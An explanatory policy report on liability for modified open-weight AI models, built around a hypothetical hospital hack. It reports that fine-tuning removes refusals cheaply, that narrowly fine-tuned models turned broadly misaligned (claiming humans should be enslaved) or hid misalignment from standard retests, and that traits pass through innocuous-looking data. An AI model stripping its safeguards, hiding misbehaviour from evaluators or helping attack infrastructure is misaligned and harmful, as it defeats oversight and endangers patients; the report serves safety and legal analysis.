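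In biology, the scores rose a lot. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert baseline. Most of the gains came from ending the refusals and from better use of a web browser. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also trailed o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On four tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, by three to five points.

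The training did little to improve the model's hacking. The model practised on 264 puzzles that involve breaking into a system, but its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every attempt to work through a simulated network, as did the other models tested. Other ways of drawing out its skill added at most four percentage points. It mostly failed at general tasks such as managing its time and using its tools, which OpenAI had already trained it to do before release.

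If weak general skills were holding gpt-oss back, a newer model without those weaknesses might gain much more from the same practice. OpenAI's closed models had clearly overcome these weaknesses by July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Open models are still behind closed ones at hacking, but the gap is narrowing, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### How long safeguards last

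OpenAI's researchers almost eliminated gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests without making it less capable. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders can usually undo ordinary safeguards within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The best tamper-resistant safeguards withstand several hundred steps in independent tests, although their developers often report much better results. Even an attack that needs thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

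The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack both the skill and the motive to remove safeguards. But one person can remove them and share the altered model, and people have already published thousands of open text models altered for this purpose. A hazard threshold should therefore assess an open model as if it had no trained refusals.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, over ten times as many as models with safeguards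 added after training.

This is the most encouraging result on open weights so far, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood a combined attack. The models were small, and the tests measured only factual knowledge, which is part of what an attacker needs. Filtering may also do little to prevent models from helping with hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can remove skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it.

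### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in ways nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

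The effect is real, but how often it appears depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the model in the original experiment gave bad answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they then tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the task before they began to misbehave. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

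So a careful modifier can often prevent the problem, but A's model is large enough to be at risk, and B may not have known to look for it. A capability test would miss the change, because the model behaves differently but has gained no skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that signals inside a model before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict its behaviour afterwards. If this finding holds up, a developer might eventually be able to warn modifiers which kinds of training are risky.

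### What tools and scaffolding add

The effect of scaffolding depends heavily on the model and the task. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real programming problems when testers made little effort to draw out its skill, and 62.2% when they made more.

Newer models seem to depend less on their scaffolding, at least for programming. In a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6%, and part of that gap may come from comparing two versions of the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three recent open models each attempted 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The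 scaffold had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

Other kinds of work show larger effects. According to *Mingbird* (2026), Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and found differences of up to 28 points for the same model. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus improved by 20.5% when it ran in its maker's own framework, but it used only ten scenarios, too few for a reliable result. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and chance alone could move a score by about half as much.

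None of these figures is for hacking, and they mostly compare one set of tools with another. Giving tools to a chatbot that had none probably makes a bigger difference. For the hospital, C's decision to give the model access to live systems may have mattered more than anything a programming benchmark could measure.

### What one model can learn from another

Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's answers, can raise an open model's abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that open models trained this way closed 25% to 39% of the gap with the stronger model on a set of chemical weapons tasks, and that one closed 71% of the same gap when trained on a newer model's answers. An open model's potential can therefore grow for years after its release, as each new frontier model provides better answers to train on.

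Bad behaviour can spread this way too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though a modifier who inspected them would have found nothing wrong.

### Testing the worst case before release

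The simplest way to allow for change is to test what a model could do after being modified. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover changes a malicious person could feasibly make. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It similarly requires signatories to use methods such as fine-tuning to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

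A liability law could do the same by applying its threshold to the altered model and specifying the attacker's skill and budget. A $1 million test would add about 1.2% to the cost of Developer A's training run, which was $83 million at $2 a chip-hour. A university that spent $300,000 on a small model could not afford the test. A cheap preliminary test could exempt models clearly weaker than ones already available from the full test.

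The test can still miss a great deal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and small sets of training data, and that an attacker might improve on both. They also could not test tools and teacher models that did not exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when others can tamper with it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

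In that case, OpenAI acted as the attacker, and its own safety group judged the result. A liability law would need outside testers for this, as for any capability test.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss risk that builds up over several releases. OpenAI gave extra weight to whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than open models that people could already download. If six developers release models in turn, each scoring four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skill, the sixth model will score 20 points higher than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk, which a fixed threshold accounts for automatically.

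Worst-case testing is most valuable for open-weight models because the developer can't undo the release. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

A developer can leave time for testing by offering a model through an API before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the full release of the weights for no later than 27 July. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July. The test came before the weights were released, but the four days left before the deadline would have been very little time to act on a bad result.

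### How wide should a safety margin be?

A legislature can also set its threshold below the level of capability it considers dangerous. The *Code of Practice* requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in capability, tests that understate what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must justify it.

Suppose a model that scores 60 on a hacking test is dangerous, and better tools and teachers add 6 points a year to what people can get out of a model. A developer that keeps its weights private and retests every year needs a margin of 6 points, since it can restrict the model before the score reaches 60. A developer that publishes its weights can't restrict the copies, which people may use for years. Five years of protection would require a margin of 30 points, so the law would have to treat any open model that scored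 above 30 as hazardous.

The burden falls on the developers and users of models that score between 30 and 60, many of which may never become dangerous. A narrower margin would bring fewer harmless models under the rule, but its protection would end sooner. A ten-point margin would last 20 months.

Nobody can choose the right margin with much confidence. The studies of scaffolding found effects ranging from almost nothing to 28 points, and changing the scaffold can also alter which model looks more capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark but 0.15 on another that tests web browsing. A single margin for all skills would therefore be too wide for some and too narrow for others, and developers would need separate evidence for hacking and for biology.

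### When to test again

Retesting replaces part of the guesswork with new measurements. Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer must assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think that its safety case no longer holds. Examples of such reasons include:

- further training, new tools, or more computing power when the model runs;
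- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- better testing methods, or other signs that the original assessment was wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it offers the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute.

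These triggers cover most of the ways a model can change, including through new tools that don't alter its weights. But the six-monthly updates apply only while a model is among its developer's most capable. If A releases a better model next year, it will no longer have to report on the old one every six months, even though people still have copies of it. A would have to reassess the old model only if it had reason to doubt its earlier conclusion.

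Retesting takes staff time and computing power, and under the *Code of Practice*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Retesting can also give false reassurance. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. When the researchers asked it to lay out its answers like computer code, the figure rose to 25%. B could have retested its security model with the usual questions, found nothing, and passed it on to C in good faith.

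A developer can act on a bad test result while its model is available only through an API. Once the weights are public, the developer can retest its own copy with the latest tools, but it can't inspect someone else's modified version unless they share it, and it can't recall the original or the modified version. It could still use the result to warn hospitals and software makers about which kinds of attack have become easier, and it could delay its next release.

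### Judging the model on the day of the harm

A court rules after these changes have happened, so the law must say which version of the model to judge. Existing law offers two options, the version at release and the version at the time of harm. A manufacturing flaw counts only if it was there when the product left the manufacturer, whereas someone who sets off explosives must pay for any harm the explosion causes, even if the charge looked safe beforehand.

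If the law judged A's model as it was on release day, A could use worst-case tests to settle in advance whether the model counted as hazardous. But the court would have to ignore the later training and tools that made the attack possible. A rule based on a list of harms works better if the model is judged as it was at the time of the attack, because the court would ask what the attacker's version contributed to the damage. Whether A should pay for what B and C added is a separate question.

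Using the later date requires no safety margin or recall, so it can work even when the weights are public. But it requires evidence that may be hard to get if the attacker ran a private copy and deleted it. It also exposes A to risks from tools invented after it released the model. A legislature could limit liability to changes that a skilled tester could have foreseen at release, but the parties would then argue about what A should have known, the kind of dispute that liability without fault is meant to avoid.

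A time limit would be simpler. The original Paris Convention allowed twenty years for claims over stolen nuclear material, which would be far too long for software that may be obsolete within three. A limit of about five years would cover the period when an open model is most likely to matter. After that, most attackers would probably have switched to something better.

The court would also have to choose the date on which to assess what the attacker could have done without A's model. Suppose A was the first to release a model that could attack a hospital network, and nine other companies had released equally capable models by the time of the attack. If the court considers everything available on the day of the attack, A can argue that its model made no difference, and so could any of the other nine if the attacker had used theirs. If the court considers only what was available on A's release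 day, A alone may remain liable for a skill that has since become widespread. The legislature could avoid both results by telling courts to ignore other models with the same dangerous skill. Each developer would then be responsible for attacks made with its own model, however many similar models were available.

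## Who should answer for a model that someone else has modified?

Even if a court can work out what the attacker's model contributed to the damage at the hospital, it must still decide whether the developer (A), the modifier (B) or the deployer (C) should pay. The law could keep A liable for every model derived from its own, or shift liability to whoever substantially changed the model. It could also use training compute to separate small changes from large ones, or make each company pay only for its own carelessness.

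### The original developer stays liable

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, imposes liability on what Tsalidis calls the chain of development. This is the sequence of frontier developers whose work contributed to the abilities or the set-up that led to the harm. It includes:

- the developer of the base model, whether the later model came from it through fine-tuning, distillation or another change after training;
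- any developer that did material fine-tuning or otherwise made the model more capable;
- any developer that released the weights that made the harmful deployment possible.

Everyone in the chain is jointly and severally liable. A developer that pays the victims can then recover part of the money from the others, which is called contribution. The court sets each developer's share by considering how much its work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much it shaped the deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm. Suppose two frontier developers contributed to a $2 billion loss and the court assigns 70% to the maker of the base model. If the victims collect everything from that company, it can recover the other developer's 30% share, or $600 million.

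Only frontier developers belong to the chain. Deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, ordinary users and accredited universities owe nothing under the Act unless a developer in the chain controls them. So if A is a frontier developer and B isn't, A pays for the effects of B's training and can't recover anything from B under the Act. The victims can still sue B for negligence.

The reasons for the rule in the bill's findings include the size of the possible losses and downstream companies' limited ability to test or safeguard a model that someone else trained. The rule also simplifies lawsuits, because the victims' lawyers only need to trace the model back to its origin.

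Its main drawback is that it weakens B's reasons to be careful. Suppose B could spend $1 million on a check that would cut the chance of a $40 million attack from 10% to 5%. The check would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so B should run it. But if A alone pays for attacks, B saves nothing by running the check, and A can't insist on it because A doesn't know who has downloaded its model. Negligence law partly solves this problem, since a court could hold B liable for skipping a check that was clearly worthwhile, but it helps less with precautions that a court can't observe.

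Under a separate clause of the Act, a frontier developer that releases open weights is strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. A could hardly argue that fine-tuning for hacking was unforeseeable, since OpenAI tried it on its own open model before release. A would have a better argument if B's training had a side effect that nobody knew about, as when researchers found that a model could pick up bad behaviour from lists of harmless-looking numbers.

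It is unclear how this clause fits with the Act's general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. The general rule has no time limit based on the release date and does not mention foreseeability. If an attack came in the sixth year, the victims would rely on the general rule, and A would argue that the specific clause overrides it. A legislature that wants a five-year limit should say that the clause is the only basis for liability after an open release.

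### The modifier takes over

In the EU, by contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A company that makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts the product on the market is liable as a manufacturer. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. If A released its model before then and B sold its version afterwards, the directive could cover B's version but not A's.

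The rule is partly meant for firms that refurbish old goods. A firm that rebuilds a washing machine knows what it changed and can test the result, whereas the original maker may not know the machine is still in use. B is in a similar position because it chose the new training data and the purpose. A modifier can escape liability by proving that its change did not affect the defective part of the product. That may be easy with a washing machine, but fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so B would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

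C is the manufacturer of the finished agent, even though it did not change the weights. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds into its product, so C could have to pay for a defect in B's model. The makers of the components can be liable too, and a victim can then collect the full sum from any liable party.

A can still be liable for a defect that its model had at release. It would usually defend itself by proving that the defect probably appeared later. But it loses that defence if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A manufacturer has control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can still supply updates.

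This clearly covers a model that A offers through an API. If A fine-tuned a copy for B, the change would be within A's control. Open weights are harder to classify. A can post a safer version of its model, but it can't install that version on B's machines. Victims could also argue that A consented to B's changes, because an open licence allows anyone to modify the model. A would answer that general permission to strangers is different from approving a particular change. The directive doesn't settle this, but if the victims' argument succeeded, the original developer would legally keep control of almost every modified open model, and the rule about modifiers would have little effect.

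Some products also change without anyone deliberately modifying them. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. If an AI system changes substantially because it keeps learning, the law treats it as a new product from the time of the change, which restarts the period in which victims can claim. That period is normally ten years, twice as long as under the ARCH Act's clause on open weights.

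The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote the software, is liable for the software's defects. But giving a product away can still be a commercial activity. If A released its weights to attract customers to its paid services, a court might well treat the release as commercial. Ramakrishnan thinks that US product liability arguably covers an open release made for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not one without a commercial motive.

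### Which modifications are substantial?

To decide whether a change is substantial, a court applying the directive must first look at product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

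B's security training probably meets the second condition, but the first depends on what A wrote before release. If A's risk assessment discussed fine-tuning for hacking, B's change was not substantial and B does not take over as manufacturer under this rule, though it might still count as one because it developed a product of its own. If A's assessment omitted hacking, B does take over. A developer that hopes to pass liability to its modifiers therefore has a reason to discuss fewer possible modifications in its risk assessment. The EU's code of practice works against this by requiring signatories to test what capabilities fine-tuning could bring out in their models.

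The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill for American states, avoids this problem because its test is what the developer could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not the developer wrote it down. The developer of a frontier model counts as its manufacturer unless somebody else has substantially altered it. To rely on this exception, the developer must prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm.

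Neither routine fine-tuning nor any change that the developer knew or should have known its release would enable counts as a substantial alteration. The exception would therefore rarely apply to open-weight models, since developers know that people will retrain them and remove the safeguards. A would keep most of the responsibility for B's version, much as it would under the ARCH Act if A were a frontier developer.

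But the product liability bill still requires a defect. The court would have to consider whether the model's safeguards were reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and whether the developer had tested for this. Following the state of the art would not automatically protect A, so a court could find A's model defective even though nobody yet knows how to train refusals that can't be removed. Such a finding would come close to making every capable open model defective, and a legislature that wants that result should choose it openly.

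Under the EU's AI Act, regulatory duties depend instead on how people use a system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, explains that a third party whose change makes a system high-risk may become the provider of the modified system. A company that repurposes an ordinary assistant for a high-risk use could take on these duties without changing the model's weights. CERRE warns that general-purpose models and agents are harder to classify because their intended purpose is less clear.

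### A line at one third of the training compute

For general-purpose models, the EU has a numerical guideline. It comes from guidance on the AI Act that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The line for A's model is therefore:

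(6 × 10²⁵) / 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

B used 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5% of that amount, so it does not become a provider.

Slaughter and May's article *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fraction as an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier can't find out how much compute the original developer used, it can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. B is below the threshold here too. But a company that fine-tuned A's model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be a provider only if it could not find out how much compute A used.

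The threshold applies only to developers other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that later training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines. If A trained its model for another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would still be the same model, but the same training by B would make B a provider.

The Commission wants companies to be able to build on existing models without taking on the duties of a frontier developer. Even a modifier above the one-third line has to document only its own changes and new training data. The line is reasonable for documentation but would work badly for liability, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission says that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act, so they do not decide who pays damages. B's lawyers might still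 argue that the one-third line is a product safety threshold under the Product Liability Directive, but the Commission's statement is a good answer.

The one-third figure appears unchanged as of early December 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers from the Commission, in which a modifier's duties may also depend on how much operational control the modifier has over the resulting system. That would be a useful addition, because A lacks operational control and C may have it.

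California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set fixed thresholds for deciding who was responsible for a modified model. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the result would have been a "derivative", and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it. SB 53's rule for counting a developer's own fine-tuning helps determine which developers the state regulates, but not who is liable when someone else retrains a model.

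### Only careless companies pay

Ramakrishnan would usually base liability on fault, so a university that carelessly fine-tuned a diagnostic model might have to pay for the resulting harm, but the developer that supplied the model would not. Developers would find the risk from modified general-purpose models hard to insure because others can alter them in so many ways.

Courts have had similar concerns about companies that make parts for other companies' products. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a sailor's family sued the makers of pumps and valves on his navy ship after he died from a disease caused by asbestos. The asbestos was in other companies' materials, which the navy had used with the equipment. California's Supreme Court rejected both the strict liability and negligence claims. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" in every product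 that someone might combine with theirs. The EU directive gives component makers a related defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

The comparison with component parts fits C's actions best, because C added tools without changing the model. It is less convincing for B's training, because B altered the component itself and the altered component did the damage. The court in *O'Neil* also left room for liability if the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm. If A's original model could have broken into the hospital with C's tools, A would look less like the maker of a sound valve. A could hardly claim that the danger was unknowable if its own tests had shown that the model could hack.

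Some people in the industry would go further and exempt the original developer altogether. Ramakrishnan cites Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who argues that liability should attach to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible but accepts that it is unclear how far a developer's duty should extend. Courts have sometimes limited such duties. For example, they have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

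A fault rule lets a judge treat different modifications differently, which a single FLOP threshold cannot do. It also gives A, B and C each a reason to take care. But if all three were careful, the hospital bears the loss unless it can recover from the attacker.

### Removed safeguards and stolen weights

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from A's model and posts the altered version for free, and a criminal uses it to shut down equipment that a patient depends on. The EU directive would not treat the hobbyist as a manufacturer, because he was not acting commercially. The injured patient would have to sue A, which would say that its model was safe until someone changed it. The patient would reply that the model's safeguards were defective from the start, because anyone could remove them in minutes.

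Because A knew that people remove safeguards, it could not rely on the directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. But the patient would still have to prove that the public is entitled to expect more of an open model. This would be difficult if every other open model had the same weakness.

Ramakrishnan is unsure how negligence law should treat removed safeguards. In one example, a developer trains its model not to defame people, and someone else fine-tunes that safeguard away and reposts the model. Holding the developer liable might make open release too expensive. This concern is reasonable for defamation but less persuasive if the safeguard was all that stopped the model from helping with a biological weapon. A developer that knows others will remove the safeguard can keep the weights private.

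Theft leads to different results under each rule:

- **Negligence:** A must take reasonable care to protect its weights. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida decision from 2008 that recognised a similar duty to guard anthrax against theft. If A's security was reasonable, it owes nothing.
- **Product liability:** A can generally escape if it never sold or distributed the model. The EU directive gives a manufacturer a defence if it did not put the product on the market. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill complicates this by listing protection against theft among the things a court must consider when it decides whether a model is defective.
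- **The ARCH Act:** A frontier developer remains in the chain even if a thief took its weights. The limits on time and foreseeability apply only to open releases, so they do not protect it.

If those limits do restrict liability for open releases, a frontier developer could be fully liable for a six-year-old model that was stolen but not liable at all for one of the same age that it published. Arnold feared that this kind of gap would lead developers to publish their weights, though the incentive would probably be weak here, because a published model can cause a great deal of harm in its first five years. Still, there is little reason to treat a developer more harshly because its model was stolen, and a legislature could apply the same time limit to both cases.

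The ARCH Act's chain also includes models made by distillation. A rival could collect answers from a frontier developer's API, in breach of the developer's terms of service, and train a new model on them. If the new model caused a catastrophe, the frontier developer might have to pay. The developer's best defence would be that its contribution was too remote, though a court might disagree if the dangerous skill came from those answers.

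### Can a contract move the liability?

A could add a term to its licence saying that anyone who modifies the model is responsible for all the harm it causes. The hospital never agreed to that licence, so the term would not stop it from suing A. At most, the term would let A recover from B any damages it pays the hospital.

The EU directive bars contracts that limit a company's liability to the injured person, but it mostly lets companies decide among themselves who bears the final cost. For example, a small software maker and a customer that builds its software into a product can agree that the customer won't pass the cost of a defect back to the software maker.

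The ARCH Act's ban on shifting liability is stricter, since it applies to promises from anyone who is not a frontier developer. This protects small customers from terms they have little power to refuse, but it also prevents some sensible arrangements. For example, a large bank might want to fine-tune a model for risky work, understand the danger and offer to pay for any accident. Since the developer could not rely on that promise, it might refuse to sell to the bank or charge it more.

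Read literally, the clause would also void ordinary insurance, because an insurer promises to cover its customer's liability and is not a frontier developer. The bill's supporters presumably don't want that. Their product liability bill avoids the problem by banning only promises from people in the model's value chain, meaning those who helped develop, distribute or deploy it. The ARCH Act could use the same wording.

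### The hospital case under each rule

We can compare the original case with a larger one, in which A trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the attack spread to many hospitals, causing $2 billion of damage. Everything else is the same, including B's 10²⁴ FLOP. We assume that none of the companies has trained a larger model, that A's release was commercial, and that A, B and C all put their versions on the market after 9 December 2026.

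| Rule | Original case: 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $40 million | Larger case: 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Nobody pays | A probably pays for everything |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody owes the hospital anything | Nobody owes the hospitals anything |
| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | A, and perhaps B and C, if the model was defective | The same |
| EU one-third guideline | B is not a provider, and the rule awards no damages | The same |
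| Negligence | None of the three pays, because nothing shows carelessness | The same |

The **ARCH Act** is the only rule in the table that gives a different result in the larger case, mainly because A used more training compute. If the damage rose to $2 billion but A had still used only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nobody would be liable under the Act. If A had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but the damage was still $40 million, A would be liable only if the attack counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, since the Act sets no minimum cost for such disruptions. The bill also covers assets whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state, so a single hospital might qualify if it served much of a small state's population.

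The $1 billion threshold covers only damage to property, so the hospitals' $2 billion in losses may not meet it. If $1.2 billion came from interrupted work and $800 million from ruined equipment, the hospitals would fall short and have to rely on the critical infrastructure test. They would probably meet that test because so many hospitals were affected.

The EU directive compensates people, not organisations. It excludes professional data and any property used only for professional purposes. A hospital therefore gets nothing for its equipment, records or interrupted work, however large the loss.

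A patient injured when a monitor failed could sue C, B and perhaps A, but would have to prove a defect, which may be hard because the agent did what its user asked. The patient could argue that the public is entitled to expect a commercial agent to refuse to attack a hospital. If the technology made the defect too difficult to prove, the court could presume it once the patient had shown that it was likely. Under the directive, the attacker's act would not reduce C's liability if C's product was defective. This rule is closer to the Indian rule on strangers than to the exceptions under *Rylands*, though the Indian rule does not require a defect.

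A member state could still do more for the hospital by making developers liable for dangerous AI models without requiring a defect. The directive doesn't allow stricter national rules on defective products, but it does allow liability on other grounds. It gives operators' strict liability for genetically modified organisms as an example.

Under the product liability bill, A would be a manufacturer regardless of how much compute it used, because the bill also covers anyone who develops, maintains or controls a model with dangerous capabilities. B might be a manufacturer for the same reason. C could be jointly liable as the deployer if its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. But the hospital would still have to prove a defect, and might not recover its purely economic losses.

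Under **negligence**, a single new fact could change the result. B might have to pay if it ignored a test showing that its model helped attackers, and C might have to pay if it gave the agent access to live systems without sensible limits. A is most at risk of liability if it knew before release that its model could break into hospitals and had no good reason to publish the weights.

In both cases, B trained the model specifically for security work, yet none of these rules makes B pay the hospital unless someone proves carelessness or a defect. The ARCH Act exempts B because B is small, even though B's training may have contributed more to the attack than anything A did.

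A rule based on a list of harms could close this gap by making liability depend on whether each company's work materially contributed to the attack. Experts could repeat the attack on a copy of the hospital's network. Suppose A's original model, with C's tools, succeeds in 2 attempts out of 100, B's version with the same tools succeeds in 60, and B's version without the tools never succeeds. B and C then both made a large difference. A might still owe something, since B built on its model, but a court would have good reason to give it a smaller share. If A's original model had instead succeeded in 55 attempts, A would have supplied most of the dangerous skill and B very little.

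## Who pays when the harm exceeds what the developer owns?

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but can collect only what the company owns. Suppose B, which fine-tuned the model behind the hospital attack, is strictly liable for the $40 million loss and has assets of $10 million. B's $1 million safety check, which cuts the chance of such an attack from 10% to 5%, is still worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected loss by $2 million. But B can't lose more than $10 million, so the check reduces its own expected loss by only $500,000, and B is better off skipping it.

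Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. It takes too little care because it ignores any harm beyond its own value, and its victims recover only part of their losses. The hospital, for example, would recover at most a quarter.

Even the richest developers could be unable to pay for the harm from a large enough catastrophe. For a sense of scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A developer's stock-market value is a poor guide to what it could pay, since its shares would probably collapse after a disaster.

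### Insolvency and precautions

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars, assuming strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to society, including expected harm | Cost to the developer, including expected liability |
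|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society, but the developer chooses the basic one. The comprehensive regime would be the developer's cheapest option only if the developer were worth more than $37.5 billion.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a precaution can then reduce the chance of liability as well as the chance of a disaster. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer pays 50 for it and owes nothing, which is less than the 60 it would expect to pay under the basic regime. A company's lawyers can also tell its managers that following best practice may save the company, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

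The advantage is limited. If the court required the comprehensive regime, this developer would still choose the basic one and risk its $5 billion. It would comply only if it were worth more than $30 billion, which is not much less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability. Under negligence, the victims of a careful developer would also get no compensation, and the victims of a careless one would share $5 billion, or 2.5% of their losses.

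Strict liability performs worst when a precaution makes a disaster smaller rather than less likely. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other. A strictly liable developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable release.

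### Punitive damages after a near miss

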